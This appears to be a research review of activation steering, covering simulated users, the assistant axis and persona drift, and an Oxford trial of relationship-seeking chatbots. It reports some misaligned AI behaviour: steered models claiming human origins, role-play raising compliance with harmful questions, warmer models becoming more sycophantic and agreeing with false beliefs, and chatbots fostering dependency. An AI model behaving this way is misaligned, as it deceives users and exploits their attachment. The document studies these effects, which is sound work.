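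Agents score lower when the simulated user is more difficult. In *ECom-Bench* (2025), Qwen-Max simulated online shoppers from written personas and GPT-4o was the agent. The agent succeeded in 58.3% of attempts with calm, patient, clear shoppers and in 40.0% with angry, impatient, vague ones. Anger alone lowered the success rate by about 3 points, impatience alone by 10 and vagueness alone by 13. The comparison used 20 tasks on which personas had a large effect, so the differences would probably be smaller on other tasks.

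Steering can also simulate difficult users. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2025) describes directions for traits such as impatience and incoherence, which a tester can add to a simulator at any strength and in any combination. On an extended version of τ-bench, these changes reduced agents' performance by about 2% to 30%. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but the size of the drop doesn't show how an agent would do with real customers, because the tester chooses how difficult the simulated ones are.

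### Building the user role vector

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the role of the user, instead of steering one trait at a time. They worked mainly with Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model.

They began with 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 types, such as programming, fiction and health advice. The model wrote a one-paragraph reflection on each conversation from the user's side and another from the assistant's. After a conversation about congratulating a graduate, for example, the user's reflection was about recognising hard work, and the assistant's was about turning general advice into wording the person could use. The two reflections in each pair differed little in topic because they covered the same conversation.

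The researchers repeated this with three phrasings of the instruction, and GPT 5 Mini removed reflections that didn't fit the assigned role. They recorded the activations at the first token of each remaining reflection. The user role vector v is the difference in means between the user's reflections and the assistant's. To steer, they added it at layer 11, to every token of the prompt and the response:

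h' = h + α·‖h‖·v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of h, so α gives the strength as a share of that norm.

Both kinds of reflection are polished paragraphs, so if the vector makes messages short and casual, the model must associate those qualities with users rather than copy them from the reflections. The vector may still represent little more than the difference between the words "user" and "assistant" in the instructions, since the first token comes before almost all of the reflection.

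Jeong and colleagues also compared the vector with directions for 20 assistant-like traits. Most pointed away from it, particularly "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", though the overlaps were modest. "Patient" pointed slightly towards it, which is a drawback if the vector is meant to produce impatient customers.

### Shorter messages and earlier exits

In the first test, the model wrote a request to an assistant for each of 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture. GPT 5 Mini rated the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they gave at once. The average rating rose from 1.51 without steering to 3.76 at α = 0.3, which was higher than when the researchers instead told the model to write as a real user would. Subtracting the vector lowered the average to 1.05.

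Thirty people rated a sample of requests on the same scales, and their average rating rose from 2.23 to 3.77. Their ratings are better evidence than GPT 5 Mini's, because the model scored the informality of steered requests at 3.66 in the main experiment but only 1.50 in the sample people rated.

Some of the brevity came from copying the written goal, which real customers don't have. About 30% of a request's words followed the goal's wording at α = 0.1, and about 63% did at α = 0.3. At higher strengths, the requests became extremely short and mostly repeated the goal. Two other models of about the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.3 8B, sometimes produced repeated or meaningless words even at α = 0.3.

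The second test measured whether the model could predict when users give up. It used 735 real conversations, each eight exchanges long, most of which had ended after the chatbot failed in some way. After each exchange, the model had to predict whether the user would continue or leave. With steering, it predicted an exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it never identified the exact moment more than 5.9% of the time.

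The higher exit rate isn't evidence that steering made the simulation more realistic, because all the real users had stayed for eight exchanges and nearly all the predicted exits came too early. At α = 0.3, the model predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first exchange. It also became worse at distinguishing good conversations from bad ones, as predicted exits rose from 52% to 69% where the chatbot had failed, but from 27% to 56% where the user had got what they wanted. Steering seems to have made the model predict that people would leave regardless of how the conversation went, but testers need simulated users who leave because the system failed.

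### Simulated students compared with real ones

The most demanding test used SimulatorArena, a benchmark with records of real students receiving maths tutoring from an AI. Qwen played each student, and a language model judge rated how similar the simulated conversation was to the real one on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering raised the average rating from 2.61 to 2.73. All of the gain came from writing style, while the rating for how similarly the students approached the problem stayed at 3.13.

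A detailed prompt without steering scored 3.50. It described the student's writing, habits and knowledge, gave the length of the real messages and asked the model to reason first. This comparison favours the prompt, because the description came from the same conversation that the judge used as the standard. A developer testing a new product has no transcripts of its future users. Still, steering didn't add much to a detailed prompt. With a description of the student's writing style, similarity fell from 3.49 to 3.20 as α rose to 0.3. With a description of how the student interacted, it rose slightly at α = 0.1, from 3.19 to 3.24, then fell to 2.97.

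The table shows why stronger steering didn't help more. It gives the share of students' messages that showed each behaviour.

| | Doubt | Misunderstanding | Mistake | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 33.7% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 37.1% |
| No steering | 39.4% | 3.6% | 12.7% | 75.1% |
| α = 0.1 | 40.5% | 4.0% | 14.8% | 73.6% |
| α = 0.2 | 45.7% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 77.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 57.2% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 73.2% |

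The strongest steering brought misunderstandings close to the real rate, but it made doubt far too common and raised mistakes to more than twice the real rate. It barely affected questions, which stayed at about double the real rate. The average gap from real students across the four behaviours grew from 16 points to 19. No single strength can correct all four, because the model already showed too much doubt before steering but misunderstood far too rarely.

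Steering also made individual students harder to recognise. For each student, GPT 5 Mini ranked the conversations at the four strengths by how clearly they showed a feature of the student's profile, such as a lack of confidence. The strength α = 0.3 came last in 38% to 39% of comparisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This is probably because adding the same vector to every student pulls them all towards the same average user. Digital twins already resemble one another too much, so this loss of variety is a serious drawback for testers who want a realistic range of users. Jeong and colleagues suggest looking for separate directions for particular behaviours within the user role.

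### Better prompts and trained simulators

Testers who can't get enough realism from steering have other options, some of which work with closed models. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) replaced descriptions such as "anxious customer" with target rates for stylistic features, such as how often the person hedges, asks questions or writes in capitals. They tested both kinds of prompt with eight personas and five customer-service agents. The target rates made the personas easier to tell apart with most models, especially GPT-5-mini, but made little difference with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model could follow the rates and still sound unnatural.

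Prompts can control actions as well as style. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models long personal profiles and ordinary errands that never mentioned the trait under test. For example, a model with a vegan's profile might have to order a meal. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted in line with the trait in 84.7% of tasks. But when the same errand was presented as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program, models kept to the trait in all four versions only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time. The benchmark also doesn't measure assistant bias, so a simulated customer that reliably orders vegan food may still be unrealistically polite.

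Developers can also train a model to play users. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators tried to tell a real conversation from a simulated one with the same user profile. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the trained TRACER-7B did. That is a much larger gain in realism than steering has produced, although the two studies measured realism differently. A simulator whose conversations look real could still be more forgiving than real customers, so developers would also need to check that agents succeed and fail with it as they do with people.

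### The assistant axis and persona drift

Research on the default assistant character helps explain why it is hard to keep models in the user's role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including consultants, teenagers, pirates and ghosts. Each model answered 240 questions under five descriptions of each role. The researchers averaged each model's activations for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

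In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to reviewers, analysts and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average for the default assistant minus the average for the roles, which gives nearly the same direction. Part of the axis exists before assistant training. When the researchers added the axis to Gemma and Llama models without that training, the models wrote more often about helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

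Subtracting the axis makes a model more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose. A model that is less like an assistant isn't necessarily more like a user, because the personas at the far end of the axis include bards and hermits. Jeong and colleagues' vector contrasts the assistant with the user specifically.

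Persona drift is a model's unsteered movement away from the assistant character, which Lu and colleagues found in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. It depends mainly on the user's latest message rather than building up gradually. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position relative to the assistant character, but only about 10% of the change since its previous response. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model close to the assistant character, and emotional disclosures moved it away. In one conversation where Qwen was playing an insider-trading broker, a series of how-to questions brought it back into the assistant's range.

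User simulators appear to drift in the opposite direction. Jeong and colleagues tracked Qwen 3.5 9B's activations over 95 conversations and found that they moved away from the user role as the conversations continued, under all four prompts they tried. This may be because a simulated user keeps reading helpful, task-focused messages from the system under test, which resemble the messages that keep a model close to its assistant character. Neither study tested this explanation.

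The evidence on drift in emotional conversations also depends on user simulators. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users, and people checked that the transcripts read naturally. The results were similar with all three, so they don't depend on one model's quirks. But all three are assistants and may share the same bias. A real person in distress might write less, explain less or stop replying. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend repeating the study with people.

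### Capping and its drawback for simulation

Activation capping, Lu and colleagues' remedy for drift, sets a lower limit on a model's position along the assistant axis. If v is the axis with length 1 and τ is the limit, the rule is

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose that v is (0.71, 0, 0.71) and h is (1, 2, 2), so that h·v is 2.12. If τ is 2, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If τ is 3, the minimum is −0.88, and the rule adds 0.88v. This gives (1.62, 2, 2.62), whose position along v is 3.

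After trying different limits and bands of layers, the researchers capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They set the limit, τ, close to the assistant's average position. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped model still accepted the broker role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

A limit at the assistant's average would push a simulated customer back towards the assistant character, which makes it too helpful. If the same capped model played both sides of the conversation and its simulated users never became hostile or reckless, the limit could also hide the failures a tester wants to find.

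A tester could adapt the method by replacing min with max in the formula, which turns the lower limit into an upper one and would stop a simulator from becoming too much like an assistant. A tester could also keep the lower limit but use the user role vector as v, so that the rule acts only when the model begins to lose the role. This would avoid constantly pushing messages that are already realistic, a push that may have contributed to the exaggerated doubt in the tutoring test. Neither study tried these versions on simulated users, and a shared limit could still make different users too similar.

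### Activations as a gauge of realism

A researcher can also use the user role vector without steering, by measuring how far a simulator's activations extend along it. This leaves the text unchanged, so it can't exaggerate the user or damage the writing. Jeong and colleagues measured it in 3,150 unsteered tutoring conversations under seven different prompts. Conversations with higher readings were more similar to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length.

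A correlation of 0.43 means the readings account for about 18% of the variation in similarity. That might be enough to help choose which of several thousand conversations a person should check first, but it is too weak to certify any one of them. The readings also tracked writing style (0.52) much better than the way students worked through problems (0.20), although the way students work through problems is more likely to determine whether an AI tutor succeeds.

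The gauge also measures resemblance to a typical user, who may be quite unlike the person being simulated. In another set of conversations, prompts that described how a particular person wrote lowered the readings. One description specified correct punctuation, numbered lists and a polite, formal tone. Some real people write like that, and an accurate simulation of them would get a low reading. A tester who discarded every conversation with a low reading would remove these people from the sample.

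The assistant axis has a similar limitation. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play a role and then asked it a harmful question, it was more likely to comply if the role had moved it further from the assistant. But "angel" and "demon" moved it about equally far, and it complied more often as the demon.

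## Steered AI systems in trials with human participants

Simulated users can't show how real people would react to an AI system with a particular character. Researchers can test this by having people talk to a steered chatbot, with its character as the treatment, like the drug in a medical trial. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), used this design to study how people become attached to AI companions. They released the results as a preprint in December 2025.

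They steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct towards and away from "relationship-seeking" behaviour. The term covers the model's attempts to seem human, such as through humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and to build a bond, such as by gradually disclosing more about itself and showing interest in the relationship.

### Training the relationship-seeking vector

The researchers needed thousands of response pairs, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They had three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama itself) write 5,510 test cases, covering situations from factual questions to requests for emotional support. A fourth model, o1-mini, rated each case on whether it was correctly labelled, natural and free of other differences between the two responses. The researchers kept the 89% that scored at least 7 out of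 10.

Many of these cases were conversations with several turns. At each of the chatbot's turns, the researchers made one training example in which it had been warm so far and another in which it had been cold. This trained the vector to have the same effect whatever came earlier in the conversation, which matters when a participant talks to the chatbot for ten minutes at a time. The researchers kept 245 of the final 16,141 examples for testing.

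Kirk and colleagues then trained candidate vectors at nine layers, using the preference method that Cao and others developed. They chose among the candidates by giving equal weight to how steeply relationship-seeking rose with steering strength and how little coherence the text lost.

Language models wrote and filtered the examples and scored the candidates, so the vector represents what language models treat as warmth. Before the main trials, the researchers checked whether people perceived it the same way.

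### Reasons for not using a prompt

In a trial, participants must not be able to change their own treatment. Someone who tells a warm chatbot to "act more like a tool" may in effect move into the group assigned a cold one, and the people who do this are unlikely to be a random sample of participants.

Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests partway through conversations. When a prompt had set the chatbot's character, a request to be less friendly lowered its relationship-seeking score by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale, removing most of the intended difference. The steered model's average score moved by less than 0.25 points. Without steering, Llama's score shifted by 4.2 points, so the stability came from the steering vector.

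This is a strong argument for steering, but the researchers ran the test at strengths of −1.5 and +1.5, beyond any they used in the main trials. A weaker vector may be easier to override, and the most important results came at a strength of 0.5.

They also argue that steering gives finer control. One unit of steering strength raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in a prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. This comparison is less convincing, because the prompted models were different from the steered one and bolder prompts might have produced larger increases. The steered model also scored about 0.2 points lower on coherence than the prompted models, on a 10-point scale.

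### Calibrating the dose with people

Bas and Novak found that a trait can weaken again at high steering strengths, which could ruin a trial that treats steering strength as a dose. If people liked the chatbot best at a moderate strength, it might simply have been warmest at that strength, or have written badly at higher ones.

Kirk and colleagues therefore tested seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, in a calibration study with 297 people. Each person read three conversations, one each with the unsteered model, a colder version and a warmer version, and then had a conversation of their own. They rated each chatbot from 0 to 100 on six scales for relationship-seeking (for example, from cold to warm) and three for coherence, clarity and grammar. They also ranked sets of four responses, and ranked four versions of the model after talking to all four at once.

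Between −1 and +1, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength, and coherence showed no significant trend. The researchers dropped the two most extreme strengths after early analyses suggested that they reduced quality, leaving −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for the main trials.

The calibration makes it unlikely that garbled text or a drop in perceived warmth explains the later results. But it covers only single conversations, and a joke that seems warm in the first conversation may seem mechanical by the third week. Its check for unwanted changes was also narrow, since a chatbot can be clear and grammatical while agreeing with everything the user believes.

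Human ratings of steered text are becoming more common. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected more than 7,000 crowd-sourced judgements of emotional tone and text quality, and found that people's quality ratings were close to automatic ones. If this holds more widely, researchers could screen many vectors automatically and use human raters only for the best. But ratings of individual texts don't show how people would respond to a steered model after talking to it for a month.

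### Two trials of different lengths

The main trial began with 2,028 adults in the UK, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. For four weeks, they talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations, which made 20 groups of about 100 people.

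Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session. Dropout did not differ detectably between the groups. If people who disliked the warmest chatbot had left, the ones who stayed would have made it look more popular than it was.

A second trial gave 1,506 people the same choice of treatments in a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey a month later. The researchers ran it to find out what a month of conversations adds to a single conversation. They drew both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to the long or the short trial, so differences between the two trials are weaker evidence than differences within either.

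Most of the results compare all participants whose chatbot had a positive steering strength with all those whose chatbot had a negative one. The researchers preferred this comparison because participants could change the unsteered model's manner more easily than a steered model's. The reported effects are therefore differences between a chatbot made warmer and a chatbot made colder. The difference between a warm chatbot and an unsteered one could be much smaller.

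| Outcome in the four-week trial | Warmer minus colder | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Engaging | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | p < 0.001 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 | p = 0.033 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
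| Emotional health | −0.02 SD | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health | +0.05 SD | −0.04 to 0.13 |

The first eight rows are points on scales from 0 to 100. The last two are in standard deviations.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether a warm chatbot could cause a similar split between liking and wanting.

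After the first session, people found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warmer chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, which narrows the gap by about 7 points over 19 sessions. (A steady fall from 11 to 4 would give an average gap of 7.5 points, more than the 5.44 in the table, so the exact sizes are less certain than the decline.) A one-session study would therefore have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth. Companies that train chatbots on users' reactions to single conversations may make the same mistake.

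The main measure of wanting was separation distress. At the end of each week, people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6.04 points higher with the warmer chatbots. It rose in all groups by an average of 1.92 points a week, plus 0.61 points a week for each unit of steering strength. The gap between the two extreme strengths was therefore about 3.7 points wider in the last week than in the first.

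The rise came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may have been a sudden reaction to the ending rather than an attachment that built week by week. Some of the general rise might also be regret about the end of a paid routine, but that wouldn't explain why the warmer chatbots had a larger effect, since everyone was paid.

Words such as "attachment" and "dependency" can also overstate what these questions measure. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The bonds could be meaningful, but the reviewers concluded that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A difference of 6 points on one question about sadness is consistent with that conclusion.

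Kirk and colleagues added a measure of behaviour, because people may not report their feelings accurately. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered to let them say goodbye to the chatbot. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay. After a month, 43.9% accepted, compared with 28.0% after a single session. Those who said goodbye had also reported more separation distress, with an average of 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who did not.

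The researchers then classified each person by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. They found that 23.4% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 20 people given a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one. The estimate rises to one in 12 when a warmer chatbot discussing emotional topics is compared with a cold one discussing politics.

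These figures are based on the direction of two trends over four weeks, although they sound clinical. They are also not separate evidence from the average ratings. Ratings fell on average for warmer chatbots and rose for colder ones, so a downward trend in liking was bound to be more common among people with warmer chatbots.

In the preprint's randomised comparison, a month with a warmer chatbot raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points. A single session had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. People with more separation distress also expressed a stronger intention, but this is a correlation, and someone who already likes the idea of an AI companion would score high on both. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk given by a researcher at the AI Security Institute on the day the preprint appeared, makes a stronger claim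 than the preprint does, that relationships with AI lead to self-reinforcing loops of attachment and distress.

### Wellbeing and beliefs about AI

Warmth had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health. The researchers scored both by combining answers about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, collected before and after the month. Attachment to the chatbot would be less worrying if people formed it because the chatbot was good for them. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out an average benefit much above a tenth of a standard deviation, at least over four weeks of short conversations. A small group could still have benefited or suffered without moving the average.

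People who discussed emotional topics felt 2.89 points better immediately after a conversation if the chatbot was warm, but this effect also shrank over the month. At the end, their emotional health was slightly worse than that of people who had discussed politics (by 0.09 standard deviations, interval 0.02 to 0.17). Compared with the single-session sample, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an opportunity cost rather than direct harm. It isn't clear why discussing policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health. People weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so the improvement may partly reflect who signed up for a month of daily sessions.

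Warmth changed people's beliefs more than their wellbeing. The largest effect in the table is on whether people saw the chatbot as a tool or a friend. This is partly a check that the steering worked, since "tool to friend" was also one of the six scales that defined relationship-seeking in the calibration. More surprisingly, after a month with a warmer chatbot, people rated AI systems in general 11.01 points higher on how conscious they *seem*, and 4.93 points higher on questions about whether they really are conscious or have feelings. Most people still thought AI systems were not conscious. A single session had no such effect on the ratings.

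### What a dose-response curve adds

A trial with two groups can show that a warm chatbot and a cold one have different effects, but it can't show what happens between or beyond them. To estimate the whole curve, Kirk and colleagues fitted equations of the form

outcome = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

where λ is the steering strength. A positive b₁ means the outcome rises with warmth at first, and negative values of b₂ and b₃ mean the rise slows and may reverse. They found this pattern for liking and for most measures of attachment, which were highest at λ = 0.5.

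An invented example shows what a simpler trial could miss. Suppose the appeal of a chatbot is 58 + 6λ − 4λ² − 2λ³:

| Steering strength λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 50 | 54.25 | 58 | 59.75 | 58 |

If researchers compared only the ordinary model (λ = 0) with the warmest one (λ = 1), they would find no difference and might conclude that warmth doesn't matter. Comparing the coldest model with the warmest would show an 8-point advantage for the warmest, and they might conclude that more warmth is always better. The peak is at a λ of about 0.54, where the slope, 6 − 8λ − 6λ², equals zero.

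In the goodbye task, the share of people who said goodbye did not differ significantly between the warmer and colder halves (p = 0.389). The curve, however, showed that goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots and also fairly common with the very coldest. At λ = −1, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths. The researchers suspect that these people were curious how such a businesslike system would handle a farewell, in which case a goodbye meant something different at each end of the scale.

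The curves also differ between outcomes. Belief that AI is really conscious rose in a straight line. An extremely warm chatbot might therefore be less likeable and less likely to cause attachment than a moderately warm one, but change users' beliefs about AI more.

Testing five strengths doesn't locate the peak precisely. A strength of 0.5 did better than 0 and 1, but the true maximum could be at 0.4 or 0.7, and the equation assumes a smooth line between the tested points. The curve also combines different people, since each person had only one strength, and some people may like the warmest chatbot best. Giving the same person several strengths in turn would test this, although a week with a very warm chatbot might affect how they judge the next one.

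### Several ingredients in one vector

The trial provides good evidence that the vector caused the effects, but much less evidence about which part of the chatbot's behaviour was responsible. Increasing the steering strength raises warmth, humour, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The mixture of traits may also change with the dose. Suppose humour appears at λ = 0.5, but claims to have had a childhood appear only near λ = 1. People might then like the chatbot less at λ = 1 because of those false claims. If it were very funny and very warm without making them, people's liking might never peak and then drop. Kirk and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. The calibration can't show whether the mixture changes, because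 it averaged six scales into a single relationship-seeking score.

Steering had effects that were not part of the intended treatment. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so people who felt understood by the warmer chatbots may have been responding partly to constant agreement. People also rated the warmer chatbots 8.93 points higher for recalling earlier conversations, even though memory was assigned separately.

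Warmth and agreement are also linked in models that are retrained rather than steered. Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes on topics such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, and were about 40 per cent more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Versions retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals. In a trial that compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one, the warm chatbot may therefore also be less accurate, whichever method the researchers use to make it warm.

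The comparison between topics has the same difficulty. In political conversations, the researchers told the chatbot to argue for each proposal, so that group had a debating opponent as well as a different subject. The researchers also studied the chatbot's influence on both groups through weekly tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable giving, and plan to report those results separately.

Researchers could separate the effects of humour, self-disclosure and claims of experience by training a vector for each and switching them on and off independently, which gives eight combinations. With 2,000 participants, each combination would have 250 people, but the test of humour would still compare 1,000 people whose AI was steered towards humour with 1,000 whose AI wasn't. Kirk and colleagues used this design to separate the effects of steering strength from those of topic and memory. The harder part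 would be making a humour vector that doesn't also add warmth, and each new vector would need its own calibration with people.

### From one Llama model to commercial chatbots

To compare their steering strengths with real products, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. GPT-4.1 rated one response per prompt for relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale, and rated the steered Llama model's responses in the same way. Among the released models, scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release (interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median model from 2025 scored the same as the Llama model at a steering strength of 0.27 (interval 0.21 to 0.39).

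This places a typical model between the unsteered Llama and the strength at which attachment peaked. The match means only that a language model gave similar scores to single responses from the two systems. It doesn't show that a little more warmth would make commercial chatbots as hard to give up as the trial's most attractive version. One model might get its score by being funny and another by asking about the user's day, and the trial doesn't show that these have the same effect. No participant talked to a chatbot at 0.27, so any estimate for that strength has to come from the curve between 0 and 0.5.

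Llama-3.1-70B is also much smaller than the leading commercial models, which can hold a better conversation and may have a stronger effect at the same warmth. The participants were paid to talk for a few minutes a day about topics from a list. People who use companion apps do so by choice, often for longer, and some want a romance, so the effects could easily be larger for them. But a user who grows bored can leave, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the colder chatbots might not have kept the attention of people who weren't paid.

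Observational studies cover some of what the trial leaves out. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that Julian De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates that changed a chatbot's character. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone". Of the posts that expressed a loss of attachment, 20% on Replika and 15% on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

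These reactions seem far more intense than a 6-point difference in sadness, and they come from people who had chosen their chatbot and, in some cases, used it for years. But Reddit users who post about Replika are not typical, and an update changes many things at once. Researchers can attribute the trial's modest effect to a known change in the model, and its participants resemble the general population. The forum posts suggest how serious the loss can be for a few people, but neither source shows what share of ordinary users would suffer badly.

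### Protecting the participants

A trial like this gives some people a chatbot designed to make them attached to it, then takes it away. The AI Security Institute and an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed and approved the research. All participants were adults who gave informed consent, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their welfare throughout.

Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. Each week, the emotional group received links to National Health Service information, and the political group received balanced news coverage. At the end, the researchers explained to everyone the study's aims, why people form bonds with machines and the debate about AI consciousness, and suggested further reading. In the closing survey, 93.2% said they had enjoyed taking part.

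These measures are better suited to detecting sudden distress than the slow attachment the study was about. People are unlikely to press a harm button because they are becoming fond of a chatbot, and someone who is becoming fond of it would be expected to report enjoyment. The weekly questionnaires could be more useful for this, since they already recorded separation distress and reliance. Researchers could decide in advance what rise would lead them to contact a participant or stop a treatment group early, as many drug trials do. A survey some weeks after the final explanation would also help show whether people who left the trial believing a little more in conscious machines had returned to their earlier view.

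Researchers also have to decide whom to admit to these trials. Heavy users of AI reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and religious participants reported 6.4 points more than secular ones. People with poorer social health found the chatbots less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. These people seem to respond more strongly to AI in general, because in 104 tests Kirk and colleagues found no group in which combining a warm chatbot with emotional topics had a reliably different effect. However, the trial had only about 100 participants per combination of treatments, so it could have missed moderate differences.

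Before assigning treatments, the researchers excluded people who failed checks of attention and engagement. Excluding lonely people or heavy users too would make a trial safer, but researchers would learn little about the people most likely to use a companion app. A compromise is to start everyone at a low steering strength and raise it only if their weekly answers give no cause for concern. However, participants who began to struggle would then receive less of the treatment, which would make the comparison between doses harder to interpret.

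## Whether steering changes conduct and leaves other traits alone

A researcher who adds a "risk-taking" vector to a simulated participant usually wants to learn how an appetite for risk affects some decision. The vector must therefore change the participant's behavior as well as its self-description, without changing its other traits and tastes. Many steering studies check only that the intended trait became stronger. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, tunes features for one personality trait at a time and leaves the expected effects on other traits to future work.

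### Two tasks and two questionnaires about risk

Kocielnik and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of what models say and what they do. They tested their nine kinds of risk-taking vector on the four small Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral models mentioned earlier, using two tasks and two questionnaires that psychologists developed for people.

In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. The player knows how many are loss cards, what each good card pays and how much a loss card costs. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses that balloon's money. In both tasks, the researchers asked the model to name in advance how many cards it would turn over or how many pumps it would make.

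The BFI-44 questionnaire measures the Big Five personality traits with 44 self-descriptions, none of which mentions risk. The researchers combined its scores into a profile that human studies link to risk-taking: high openness and extraversion, and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, including several kinds of gambling. The model completed the tasks and questionnaires in separate conversations, because describing itself as bold might lead it to play boldly to match.

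Instead of collecting written answers, the researchers read the probability that the model gave to each possible answer. The score for the card task is

L = ln [P(more than 16 cards) / P(16 cards or fewer)]

Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to turning over more than 16 cards when the vector is added, and 20% when it is subtracted. L is then 0.41 and −1.39 respectively, a swing of about 1.8. If random directions at the same strength produce swings with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect is 9 of these "control SDs", well above the researchers' threshold of 3.5. A swing of 0.5 would be 2.5 control SDs and would not count.

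### Words without conduct, and conduct without words

The table shows the median effects in control SDs. Each test of behaviour is one method applied to one model in one task.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour tests passed | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
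| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

Vectors built from descriptions of people, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure", passed 31 of 40 tests of self-report but none of the 40 tests of behaviour. The steered models described themselves as more daring but played much as before. Even at up to eight times the original strength, the vectors had an average effect on behaviour of no more than 1.3 control SDs.

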